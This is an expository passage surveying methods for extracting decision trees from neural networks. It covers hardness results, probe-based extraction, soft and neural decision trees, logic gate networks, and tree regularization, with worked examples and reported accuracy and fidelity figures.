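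Suppose a graph has 100 points and 150 edges, and we want to know whether 60 points can cover all the edges or 66 are necessary. With ℓ + 1 = 10,000, the smallest tree has at most 2,115,000 leaves in the first case and at least 2,160,000 in the second, so an algorithm that finds the smallest tree would also tell us which case holds. Queries don't help, because anyone can answer them from the list of edges without knowing the smallest cover. Koch and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even when the algorithm receives a full description of the function, so reading the network's weights cannot remove the difficulty in general.

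Most users would accept a tree slightly larger than the smallest one, but Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, show that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard. They combine *r* copies of a function to multiply a small gap in tree size, so that with 25 copies a gap of 10% becomes a factor of about 10.8. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists a similar result for formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are sets of if-then rules for one class.

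The best known algorithms have these running times, with constants left out:

| Setting | Running time grows as | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tree, any distribution of inputs | 2^n | s |
| Larger tree allowed, any distribution | n^(log s) | Up to n^(log s) |
| Queries, all inputs equally likely | poly(n) · s^(log log s) | s |

For 100 features and a tree with 32 leaves, 2^n is about 10^30, n^(log s) is 10 billion, and s^(log log s) is only 3,125. The second algorithm, by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989), may return a tree far too large to read, and Koch and colleagues report no progress on this since then. The third, by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan (2022), is nearly fast enough, but its guarantee assumes that features are independent coin flips, which real features rarely are. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) builds on it with an algorithm that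 also tests whether the inputs are close enough to uniform for its guarantee to hold.

Some algorithms avoid the difficulty by returning something other than a tree. According to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), Kushilevitz and Mansour did this. Their algorithm outputs a polynomial, which predicts well but doesn't help someone who wants a readable tree.

These are worst-case results, so a greedy method such as TREPAN could still find a good tree for most of the networks that people train. But they explain why no one has been able to give TREPAN the guarantee that Craven found it lacked.

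### Finding the tree in the activations

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, gets around the hardness results by assuming something about the network's hidden activations. Suppose the network computes a small tree. Each partial path from the root corresponds to a statement such as "x3 is true and x8 is false". The assumption is that, for every partial path *S*, some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false:

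w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x

Here φ(x) is the list of all hidden activations for input *x*, and AND_S(x) is the truth value of the statement. The weight vector w_S must also have length at most τ. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis. Much of the support for that hypothesis comes from studies of language models.

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it searches for the partial paths:

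1. Start with the empty path.
2. For each candidate path, train a linear probe, a model that tries to predict from a weighted sum of the activations whether the path's conditions hold.
3. Discard the candidates whose probes fail.
4. Extend each remaining path by one condition in every possible way, and return to step 2.

Without the probes, the number of candidates would be huge, since 100 features allow about 2.5 billion paths of up to five conditions. Boix-Adserà proves that small weights can represent only a limited number of these paths at once, so most wrong candidates must fail the probes. All the true paths pass by assumption.

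The second phase assembles the tree. For each surviving path, the algorithm estimates the share of all inputs that satisfy the path's conditions and get a "yes" from the network, minus the share that satisfy them and get a "no". Suppose a tree has two leaves. At the first, these shares are 35% and 5%, a difference of 0.30. At the second, they are 5% and 55%, a difference of −0.50. The tree answers "yes" at the first leaf and "no" at the second, so its fidelity is 35% + 55% = 90%. In general, the absolute differences at the leaves add up to twice the fidelity minus 1, which here is 0.80, so the best tree is the one with the largest total. Dynamic programming finds it by computing the best subtree of each size below each path, starting with the longest paths and reusing these results for shorter ones.

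Boix-Adserà proves that this takes polynomial time if all inputs are equally likely. For other distributions, the time also depends on 2^r, where *r* is the depth of the tree. 2^r stays manageable for a balanced tree, because its depth is about the logarithm of its size. But if every test in a tree has a leaf on at least one branch, a tree with only 31 leaves has a depth of 30, so 2^r is about a billion.

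The assumption is also strong. The encoding must be exact for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur in practice, and the algorithm trains its probes on uniformly random inputs. The theorem doesn't help with a network that computes the majority of 21 inputs, because no small tree computes that function.

To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth from 2 to 5, using 100 yes/no features, and trained a five-layer network on examples labelled by each tree. The implementation kept only a fixed number of the best paths at each level.

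| Depth | Paths kept per level | Average number of probes | Accuracy of the five extracted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 100% for all |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 100% for all |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 100% for all |
| 5 | 200 | 131,617 | 94% to 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 97% to 100% |

At depth 5, half a million probes are only 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would need. With ten paths per level, accuracy at that depth fell to between 69% and 81%. These results show that trained networks can encode partial paths well enough for the method to work. But every network was trained on data generated by a small tree, and Boix-Adserà leaves tests on real data to future work.

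### Trees inside a repeated computation

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the approach to graph problems. Some of these have a simple step-by-step solution but no small tree. One example is deciding whether a path of at most two edges connects two given points. The answer is "yes" if the two points share an edge or if some third point shares an edge with both. Each branch of the tree that ends in "no" must therefore check a missing edge for every third point, and either of that point's edges to the two given points could be the missing one. By the same kind of argument as for the majority function, a tree for graphs with 22 points needs at least 2^20, or about a million, "no" leaves.

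Le and Weber therefore extract a small tree that describes one step and apply it repeatedly. Each point in the graph holds one bit and updates it every round, using a tree that can test the bits of neighbouring points. They assume that, for each partial path of the tree, the original network linearly encodes what this process would compute with that path as the update rule. Under that assumption, they prove that probes and dynamic programming can recover the tree. But the running time grows exponentially with the number of points, so the guarantee is useful only for small graphs of fixed size.

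Le and Weber's experiments used six points and six rounds, and the results were much weaker than Boix-Adserà's. For trees of depth 2, the original network was 100% accurate, but the extracted model reached only 74% to 76%, even when the search tried every possible probe. The extracted model reached about 90% at depth 3 and 63% to 69% at depths 4 and 5, where the original networks were only 78% to 89% accurate. Since exhaustive search did not help at depth 2, the low accuracy there must come from either the encoding or the assembly of the trees, which Le and Weber had to do by sampling instead of the full calculation.

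## What does a soft decision tree gain, and what does it cost?

A small tree is hard to find partly because each test must send an input either left or right. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a tree in which each node sends every input down both branches with learned probabilities. Gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, can then train the whole tree at once, as it does a neural network. Frosst and Hinton also distil a network into the tree by using the network's outputs as training targets.

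### Branches, paths and leaves

Each internal node *i* has a bias b_i and a list of weights w_i, one for each input feature, which Frosst and Hinton call a filter. The probability of taking the right branch is

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

where σ is the logistic function and x·w_i is the weighted sum of the features. The constant β sets how sharp the split is. If the total in the inner brackets is 0.5, the probability is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 10.

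The path probability of a leaf, P^ℓ(x), is the product of the branch probabilities on the path from the root to that leaf. Suppose a lender's soft tree has depth 2, and for one applicant the right-branch probabilities are 0.8 at the root, 0.3 at the left child and 0.6 at the right child.

| Path | Path probability | Leaf's probability of "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.1 |
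| Left, right | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Right, left | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Right, right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.7 |

The probabilities in the last column are the same for every applicant. Each leaf has one learned number φ_k per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities, Q_k = exp(φ_k) / Σ_j exp(φ_j).

The tree's prediction can come from its most likely leaf or from an average of all its leaves, weighted by path probability. Here the most likely leaf gives a 70% probability of approval, so the lender would approve. But the path to that leaf has less than half the total probability, and the weighted average of all four leaves is only 44%, so a lender using the average would refuse. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but they use the most likely leaf because an average depends on every filter in the tree.

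Averaging also takes more computation, since each extra level doubles the number of leaves. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a low-power medical chip that reduces this computation by choosing branches at random according to the learned probabilities. The average over many runs approaches the exact answer.

### Training on the network's outputs

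For each training input, Frosst and Hinton compare every leaf with a target distribution T and weight the result by the leaf's path probability:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ

This follows their description in words. The formula printed in the paper has an additional logarithm, which would apply to a negative number.

If the target for the applicant above is "approve" with probability 1, the loss is 1.05. Raising the right child's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 moves some of the path probability to the leaf that favours approval, and the loss falls to 0.95. Gradient descent needs the loss to change gradually like this. With a hard split, a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every training example on the same side, so the error stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

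The network's outputs are called soft targets because they spread probability over several classes. For an image labeled 3, the network might give 85% to 3, 12% to 8 and the rest to other digits. Unlike the label, these probabilities indicate that the image also resembles an 8. This extra information is especially useful low in the tree, where few examples reach each node.

Training can still stall if a node sends nearly everything to one side. The logistic function is almost flat there, with a slope at a probability of 0.99 about 25 times smaller than at 0.5. Frosst and Hinton therefore penalise unbalanced splits. They first compute the average share of inputs that node *i* sends right, weighting each input by its probability of reaching the node:

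α_i = Σ_x P^i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P^i(x)

The penalty is

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)]

where λ sets its strength. A node that splits its inputs evenly adds 0.69λ, and one that sends 99% of them right adds 2.31λ. Even splits make less sense near the leaves, where a node may only have to separate a common class from a rare one. The penalty's strength therefore halves with each level. Lower nodes also estimate α_i over a longer run of training batches, because few inputs in each batch reach them.

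### Accuracy and fidelity

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), Connect4 (predicting a game's outcome from a board position) and Letter (capital letters). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Depth of distilled tree | Trained on labels | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63 | 80.60 | Not reported |
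| Letter | 9 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

Distillation improved accuracy by two to three percentage points each time. On MNIST, the improvement closed about half of the gap between the directly trained soft tree and the network. On Letter, where the teacher was an ensemble of networks, it closed only a sixth.

These experiments do not measure fidelity. The MNIST targets combined the network's predictions with the true labels, so the tree was not trained only to imitate the network. The accuracies still imply that fidelity lies between 96.0% and 97.6% on MNIST, and between 76.9% and 85.1% on Letter. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' later experiments, an ordinary CART tree trained on another network's predictions for Letter reached a fidelity of 85.2%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that soft splits are not always better at imitating a network.

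### Is a path of filters an explanation?

Frosst and Hinton explain a decision by listing the filters on the most likely path and the direction taken at each. An image filter has one weight per pixel, so a reader can view it as a picture. In a depth-4 tree for MNIST, one of the lowest filters separates 3s from 8s by checking the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The root filter for Connect4 separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

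These filters are informative, but the first is a favourable case because only two digits remain likely at that node. A filter near the root has to divide ten digits into groups using one weighted sum, so ink in one place can cancel ink in another. The depth-8 tree has 255 filters, and a single path contains eight of them, with 6,272 weights in total. Frosst and Hinton did not test whether readers could use the filters to predict or correct the tree's decisions.

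Later work is more sceptical about soft trees. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that soft oblique splits are usually much harder to interpret than axis-aligned splits, which test a single feature and often suit tabular data better. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a soft tree with 63 internal nodes classified about 90% of cases correctly, compared with about 98% for a neural network and 57% for a standard tree. The soft tree had 445 parameters, almost as many as the network, and the paper acknowledges that both models offer little or no interpretability.

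*Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) provides software that draws the tree with its split probabilities and leaf values. One variant also gives each node the outputs of its parent and grandparent, so a reader can no longer interpret a split on its own.

Even a clear path through a soft decision tree explains only the tree's decision. Frosst and Hinton state that their tree works in a completely different way from the network, and they intend it to replace the network. In Zhou's terms, this is rule extraction using networks, so the tree does not show an auditor how a deployed network reached a decision.

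### Learned features inside the tree

A soft tree that tests raw pixels has to recognise a shape separately in every position. Convolutional networks avoid this by sliding small filters across the image and building more complex features from the results. Several researchers have therefore put convolutional features inside the tree.

In *Deep Neural Decision Forests*, Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues (2015) let a deep network control the splits. Each of its output units supplies the total for one node, which the logistic function turns into a branch probability. Training alternates between the network and the leaves. While the network stays fixed, training repeatedly updates each leaf's class probabilities according to the leaf's share of the probability given to the correct label. In the lender's example, the fourth leaf contributes 0.336 of the total 0.444 probability of approval, so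 its share for this applicant is 76% if "approve" is the correct label.

On MNIST, replacing the final layer of a standard convolutional network with ten trees of depth 5 reduced the error from 0.9% to 0.7%. A forest of 80 soft trees without hidden layers had an error of 2.8%. Kontschieder and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's top five. The error fell from 10.02% to 7.84%. They attribute this improvement to the forests, but they also trained the two models with different batch sizes, 50 and 100,000 images.

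The ImageNet model is far too large to read. It has 30 trees of depth 15, with almost a million splits in total, and each split takes a weighted sum of 500 unnamed network features. Hehn, Kooij and Hamprecht also object, in *End-to-End Learning of Decision Trees and Forests* (2019), that this design no longer sends each input through only a few nodes, which is a main attraction of decision trees.

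*Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018) places small networks throughout the tree. A router at each internal node chooses the branch, transformers on the connections turn the input into new features, and a solver at each leaf predicts the class. The tree grows one leaf at a time. At each leaf, the algorithm tries adding a split and adding another transformer, and keeps the better option if it improves results on held-out data. Once growth stops, gradient descent adjusts all the parts together.

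Tanno and colleagues tested which components matter by growing trees without transformers and models without routers. A model without routers is an ordinary convolutional network. The table gives test errors in per cent for the largest configuration on each dataset. CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full adaptive tree, all paths | 0.64 | 8.31 |
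| Full adaptive tree, one path | 0.69 | 8.32 |
| No routers | 0.74 | 9.29 |
| No transformers, all paths | 3.18 | 39.29 |

The tree structure reduces the error on CIFAR-10 by one point, whereas the transformers reduce it by 31. Even without transformers, the splits use learned features, because the routers are small convolutional networks. A low error therefore also requires features that build on one another along the path.

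These same features make the path hard to read. A test near the bottom applies to an image that several layers have already transformed, and a path through the CIFAR-10 tree uses about a million weights on average. The overall structure can still be meaningful, as in one tree that separated natural from man-made objects and then road vehicles from other vehicles. This shows which classes the tree groups together, but not what it detects in a particular photograph. Tanno and colleagues caution that the most accurate grouping need not match human intuition.

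*A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (Ghods and Cook, 2019) lists MNIST errors of 5.55% for the soft tree and 0.29% for the adaptive tree. This exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is for Frosst and Hinton's tree without distillation and the second is for an ensemble of eight adaptive trees. The distilled soft tree's error is 3.24%, and a single adaptive tree's is 0.64%.

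### What hardening removes

Hardening a soft tree can mean two things. The milder form keeps every weighted sum but follows only one path. This loses little accuracy if the branch probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, and Kontschieder et al. and Tanno et al. both found that training pushes them toward those values. In the adaptive trees, following a single path raised the classification error by at most 0.06 points.

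The stronger form of hardening also turns each weighted sum into a test of one feature, so that people can read it. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) trained soft trees to imitate hand-written controllers for simple games, then kept only the feature with the largest weight at each node. In CartPole, where the player pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, a soft tree of depth 3 agreed with the controller on 94.5% of moves, but agreement fell to 50.0% after hardening. The soft tree balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, and the hardened tree for about 42.

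The loss is probably so large because balancing the pole depends on its angle and angular speed together, and keeping one feature per node discards the relationship between them. One rule that works is to push right whenever three times the angle plus the angular speed is above zero. Ding and colleagues' own design uses one tree to form weighted sums and a second tree to test them. At a total depth of 3, hardening lowered its agreement from 95.4% to 83.8%.

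They also found that repeated training runs produced different trees. In a lunar-landing game, the average distance between the weights of two soft trees trained the same way was 0.50 on their scale, compared with 0.92 between a trained tree and a random one. Two trees that imitate the same teacher can therefore provide different explanations of its moves.

### Distillation into logic networks

A related approach trains a network of soft logic gates, then converts it into exact Boolean operations. Each gate takes two inputs and averages the outputs of several candidate functions, such as "and" and "or", weighted by learned probabilities. During training, "a and b" can be computed as ab, and "a or b" as a + b − ab. If the inputs are 0.9 and 0.8, and the gate gives "and" a probability of 70% and "or" 30%, its output is 0.80. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function.

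Hardening can fail here even when every gate strongly favors one option. Gerlach (2026) proves this by construction in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. Suppose 100 gates each choose "always on" with probability 5% and "always off" with probability 95%, and the network gives the right answer when their outputs add up to 5. The soft network is right, because 100 × 0.05 = 5. Hardening turns every gate off, so the total drops to 0. A hard network with five gates on would have been correct.

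Two remedies make the gates adapt to hard choices during training. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the choice of gate, which reduces the accuracy lost in hardening by 98%. Gerlach hardens gates partway through training and lets the rest adapt. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 66.4% accuracy when all its gates were hardened at once after two-thirds of the training, compared with 64.6% when they were hardened at the end. A more elaborate method that hardened gates one by one did no better, at 66.3%. The hardened network is still too large to read, with 80,000 gates in each of its last two logic layers.

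Much smaller logic networks are possible for tabular data. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distil conventional networks into models that first turn each feature into yes/no conditions. Logic gates combine these conditions, and a final layer counts the active gates that support each class. Training alternates between choosing the gates' functions and choosing the connections between them. The loss is

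α T² KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + (1 − α) CE(p_student, label)

where KL measures how far the student's class probabilities differ from the teacher's, CE is the usual error against the true label, and α balances the two. In the KL term, a temperature T makes both sets of probabilities less extreme by dividing the class scores before the softmax. With two class scores of 6 and 2, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, but 73% and 27% at T = 4. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence on training from shrinking as T grows.

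Suh and Jha tested four variants on 20 datasets and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. The averages and counts below are calculated from their individual results.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy | Datasets better / equal / worse than without distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 85.5% | – |
| Logic network without distillation | 76.9% | – |
| Distilled, with design and loss settings searched together | 77.1% | 10 / 2 / 8 |
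| Distilled, with a fixed design | 77.9% | 11 / 0 / 9 |
| Distilled only while choosing functions | 76.4% | 9 / 1 / 10 |
| Distilled only while choosing connections | 76.9% | 11 / 2 / 7 |

On average, distillation therefore closes little of the gap to the teacher. Suh and Jha emphasise that at least one variant matched or beat the undistilled network on every dataset except Stroke. But picking the best of four variants by test accuracy favours distillation, because some will do well by chance. The largest gain was 15.6 points on a liver dataset, from a variant trained with a single random seed. The other three variants gained 0.5 to 4.6 points on that dataset.

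Distillation may be more useful for saving time. On a large census dataset, searching for the best logic network design and training it took about 13 hours and gave 82.64% accuracy. Training with distillation and no search took about 3 hours and gave 82.60%. The comparison does not include a network trained without either distillation or the search, so it does not show how much distillation contributed.

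One distilled network for hepatitis C is small enough to trace by hand. It uses four of twelve features, and for one patient it counts 8 votes for disease and 7 for health. Suh and Jha trace the disease votes to a level of the enzyme ALP above 40.62 and low levels of the enzymes AST and GGT. Their explanation leaves out the seven votes for health, which almost changed the result. But it gives a doctor something specific to question, because the network counts a low AST level towards disease even though liver damage commonly raises AST.

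## Can a network be trained so that a small tree describes it?

Networks that are equally accurate can draw very different boundaries between classes, and a tree can copy some of these boundaries more easily than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, use this freedom to steer training towards networks that a small tree can imitate. Their method, tree regularization, minimises

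error on the training labels + λ Ω(W)

where W stands for all the network's weights, Ω(W) measures the size of a tree fitted to the network's own predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is still an ordinary network and the tree only approximates it, unlike networks built to be read exactly as formulas.

### Average path length

The penalty Ω is the average path length, which is the average number of tests an input passes through to reach a leaf. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) shows a tree with three tests, fitted to a network's predictions for 5,000 cases with yes/no features.

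| Path | Prediction | Cases | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 off | No | 2,546 | 1 |
| Feature 1 on, 4 off | No | 1,744 | 2 |
| Features 1 and 4 on, 5 off | Yes | 587 | 3 |
| Features 1, 4 and 5 on | No | 123 | 3 |

The average path length is (2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3) / 5,000, or about 1.63. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the number of nodes because someone working out a prediction by hand follows only one path. They also tried penalising the number of nodes, but as they raised λ, the networks tended to jump from a complicated solution to a trivial one.

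### The training loop

Gradient descent can't use the true path length for the same reason that it can't train hard splits: most tiny changes in a weight leave the fitted tree as it was. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the path length from the first network's weights. The surrogate's output changes smoothly, so gradient descent can use it in place of the true path length. Training alternates between the two networks:

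1. Run the main network on the training inputs and turn each output into a yes or no.
2. Fit a tree to these answers, prune it on held-out data, and compute its average path length.
3. Store the main network's current weights together with this path length.
4. At intervals, such as every 25 epochs (passes through the training data), retrain the surrogate on the stored pairs by minimising its squared error.
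5. Adjust the main network's weights to reduce the training error plus λ times the surrogate's prediction, and return to step 1.

The surrogate has one hidden layer of 25 units and typically learns from 50 to 100 stored pairs. Wu and colleagues add pairs from random weights and from separate training runs without the penalty, and drop old pairs as the main network's weights change. But the surrogate takes every weight of the main network as an input, so for their largest sepsis network, which has 41,400 weights, it needs about a million weights of its own. With so few examples, it can probably predict path lengths only for networks similar to those it was recently trained on.

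### Accuracy at the same path length

The 2017 experiments mainly used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward.

| Task | Data | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 100 sequences of 50 steps, with 14 yes/no features | Whether feature 1 is on while a certain hidden state is active |
| Sepsis | 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 hourly measurements | Five outcomes, including death and mechanical ventilation |
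| HIV | 53,236 patients, with 40 features every four to six months | 15 outcomes, including the success of therapy |
| Speech | 6,303 recordings, with 26 acoustic features | Whether a sound is a stop consonant, such as "b" or "g" |

Wu and colleagues compared tree regularization with two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). They fitted trees to all the networks and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

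On the artificial sequences, tree regularization reached an AUC of about 0.9 with a path length of 10, whereas L1 and L2 needed more than 25. At equal path lengths, its AUC was higher by 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis (paths of 2 to 10 tests) and speech (20 to 30 tests), and by 0.03 to 0.15 for predicting a low immune-cell count in HIV patients (10 to 15 tests). This may be because tree regularization favors boundaries that a tree can copy with few tests. In a simpler experiment with two features, it produced steps parallel to the axes, while strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the curved boundary into a nearly straight line.

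The comparison with unpenalised networks is less favourable. For ventilation, the path lengths in the next table are totals for all five sepsis outcomes.

| Task and model | AUC | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, network without penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| Speech, λ = 10 | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| Speech, λ = 500 | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| Speech, λ = 800 | 0.747 | 22.7 |
| Speech, directly trained tree | 0.867 | 59.2 |
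| Ventilation, network without penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| Ventilation, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 61.0 |
| Ventilation, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| Ventilation, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| Ventilation, logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 |
| Ventilation, directly trained tree | 0.851 | 76.2 |

A moderate penalty shortened the sepsis trees by a third without lowering AUC. Stronger penalties did lower it, and at λ = 5,000 the network did worse than logistic regression on all five sepsis outcomes. On speech, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the path length fell below 28. In 2017, Wu and colleagues considered paths of up to 25 tests short enough to follow by hand. In 2021 they were stricter, accepting paths of up to 10 and describing those beyond 20 as extremely hard or impossible to understand. By the 2021 standard, the method did not produce a readable tree for speech without a large loss of accuracy.

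Wu and colleagues shortened the speech tree further by using the GRU to correct a hidden Markov model, which assigns each moment to one of a few dozen states. The combined model had an AUC of 0.929 with a path length of 10, but the tree describes only the GRU's corrections. The AUC was still 0.913 when the path length was zero.

A short tree can also look more correct than it is. The three-test tree above, from the artificial sequences, misses about half of the true positives, though Wu and colleagues regard it as recovering the rule that generated the labels. The tree requires feature 4, which, according to their published probabilities, is on only half the time when the relevant hidden state is active.

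### Stability and running time

On the artificial sequences, a strong penalty gave trees with the same structure in seven of ten runs from different starting weights, and the 2017 paper describes the procedure as robust. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, however, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) call the original method "unreliable" because they found that the surrogate's accuracy was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions.

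They made three changes. They created extra training pairs for the surrogate by averaging recent weight vectors in random proportions, which cut its mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. They fixed the tree learner's random seed so the same predictions always gave the same tree, which cut the error from 0.116 to 0.024 in a separate test. They also pruned subtrees that did not improve predictions on held-out data.

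*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) independently tested the original version. It obtained usable results on only three of eight datasets, because on the others a stronger penalty did not reliably shorten the paths. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the two networks together have too many adjustable parameters. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024), which applies tree regularization to power grids, likewise warns that the regularization's effect depends on how accurately the surrogate predicts path length.

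On the three datasets that worked, training with the surrogate took 30 to 73 times as long as with Schaaf and colleagues' own penalty. Wu and colleagues had reported that it took less than twice as long as L2 on speech. This is probably because the surrogate adds relatively little to the training time of a slow recurrent network but accounts for most of it when the main network is small. In the 2019 experiments on intensive-care data, an epoch with L2 took 2.4 seconds, while each update of the surrogate took about 27 seconds.

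### A small tree for each region

A single small tree may be too strict a requirement if different rules apply to different groups. Doctors, for example, don't expect the same treatment rules for mildly and severely ill patients. A strong global penalty can force the network to ignore such differences, or to predict the same outcome for everyone in a small group while keeping complicated rules for a larger one. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions, ideally chosen by experts, and ask for a small tree in each, using a separate surrogate for each region.

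They first tried adding up the path lengths of all regions, but this had the same fault, because the network could lower the sum by making one region trivial. Penalising only the region with the longest paths avoided that, but training then alternated between two regions, simplifying one while the other grew more complex. It took about 900 epochs, nine times as long as with other penalties.

The final version uses a function called sparsemax, which puts weight on only the few most complex regions. It subtracts the same threshold from every path length and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to 1. For regions with path lengths of 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0, the threshold is 4.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The penalty therefore simplifies the first two regions together and does not affect the third.

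Wu and colleagues tested the penalties on an artificial problem with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One global tree | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The problem was designed to have different boundaries in different regions, so it favours the regional penalties. The regional penalties also had the highest test scores on four public datasets, including Adult and the telescope data from ECLAIRE's tests. On these datasets a clustering algorithm chose the regions, although Wu and colleagues call it essential that regions correspond to categories people understand. A reader who can't tell which region a case belongs to doesn't know which tree to use.

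The medical regions are easier to recognise. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues divided intensive-care patients into three groups by a standard organ-failure score, and the network predicted which patients were receiving treatments such as ventilation. For the least ill group, the ventilation tree had three tests, all on oxygen supply or blood oxygen. For the most ill, it had one, which predicted ventilation if a patient's consciousness score was at most 12.9. An intensive-care doctor agreed that consciousness was a key factor. But doctors often sedate ventilated patients, which lowers this score, so the test may partly detect the treatment rather than the need for it. The same doctor also noticed that the ventilation and sedation trees were similar, and suggested adding ventilation status to the definition of the regions.

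### The tree against a directly trained tree

In the speech results, the penalised network has an AUC of 0.900, against 0.867 for a directly trained tree twice the size of the one that imitates the network. The imitating tree has a path length of 28.4, but its answers differ from the network's on 15% of test cases, so the AUC of 0.900 does not describe the tree's answers. Across the 2017 tasks, fidelity ranged from 81% to 93%, and the regional trees averaged 89%.

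Wu and colleagues accept imperfect fidelity because they want the network to handle difficult cases that a small tree would get wrong. They point out that users can run both models and take extra care when the two disagree. This is sensible, but the tree offers no explanation for the roughly one case in ten where they disagree, and these may well be the cases where a doctor most wants one.

A fairer test compares extracted trees directly with trees trained on the data. Wu and colleagues did this in 2021 for one sepsis treatment, drugs that raise blood pressure. Trees extracted from penalised networks had higher AUCs than CART trees with the same path length, especially at medium lengths. In the regional study, an HIV specialist also preferred an extracted tree to one trained directly on the same high-risk patients, because its splits contained more genetic information about the virus. These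 results are encouraging, but one treatment and one doctor's preference don't show that the extra training is generally worthwhile.

### Penalties without a surrogate

Schaaf and colleagues replace the predicted path length with a penalty that depends only on the weights:

λ₁ Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ_orth Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁

where W_l holds the weights into layer *l*, with one column per unit, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term pushes most weights towards zero. A first-layer unit with weights (1, 0) responds to one feature only, like an axis-aligned split. The second term discourages units from duplicating one another. Two units with weights (1, 0) would incur a penalty, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) would not.

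Compared with no penalty, this raised fidelity from 81% to 92% on hospital readmissions, from 89% to 94% on passenger survival on the Titanic, and from 86% to 90% on diabetes diagnosis. It made little difference on the other five datasets, where fidelity was already at least 93%. It did poorly on the two-feature problem with a curved boundary, the only dataset where tree regularization was clearly better.

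Stronger penalties usually made the trees more faithful but less consistent. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting weights, extracted a tree from each, and counted the test cases on which all ten trees agreed. On the Titanic data, shortening the average path from 7.9 tests to 2.4 raised fidelity from 91% to 98% but lowered agreement from 100% to 70%. A tree can therefore describe its own network almost perfectly while another network, trained in the same way, follows different rules. Very short trees can also explain too little. The tree from one network that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous only tested whether the mushroom had no odour.

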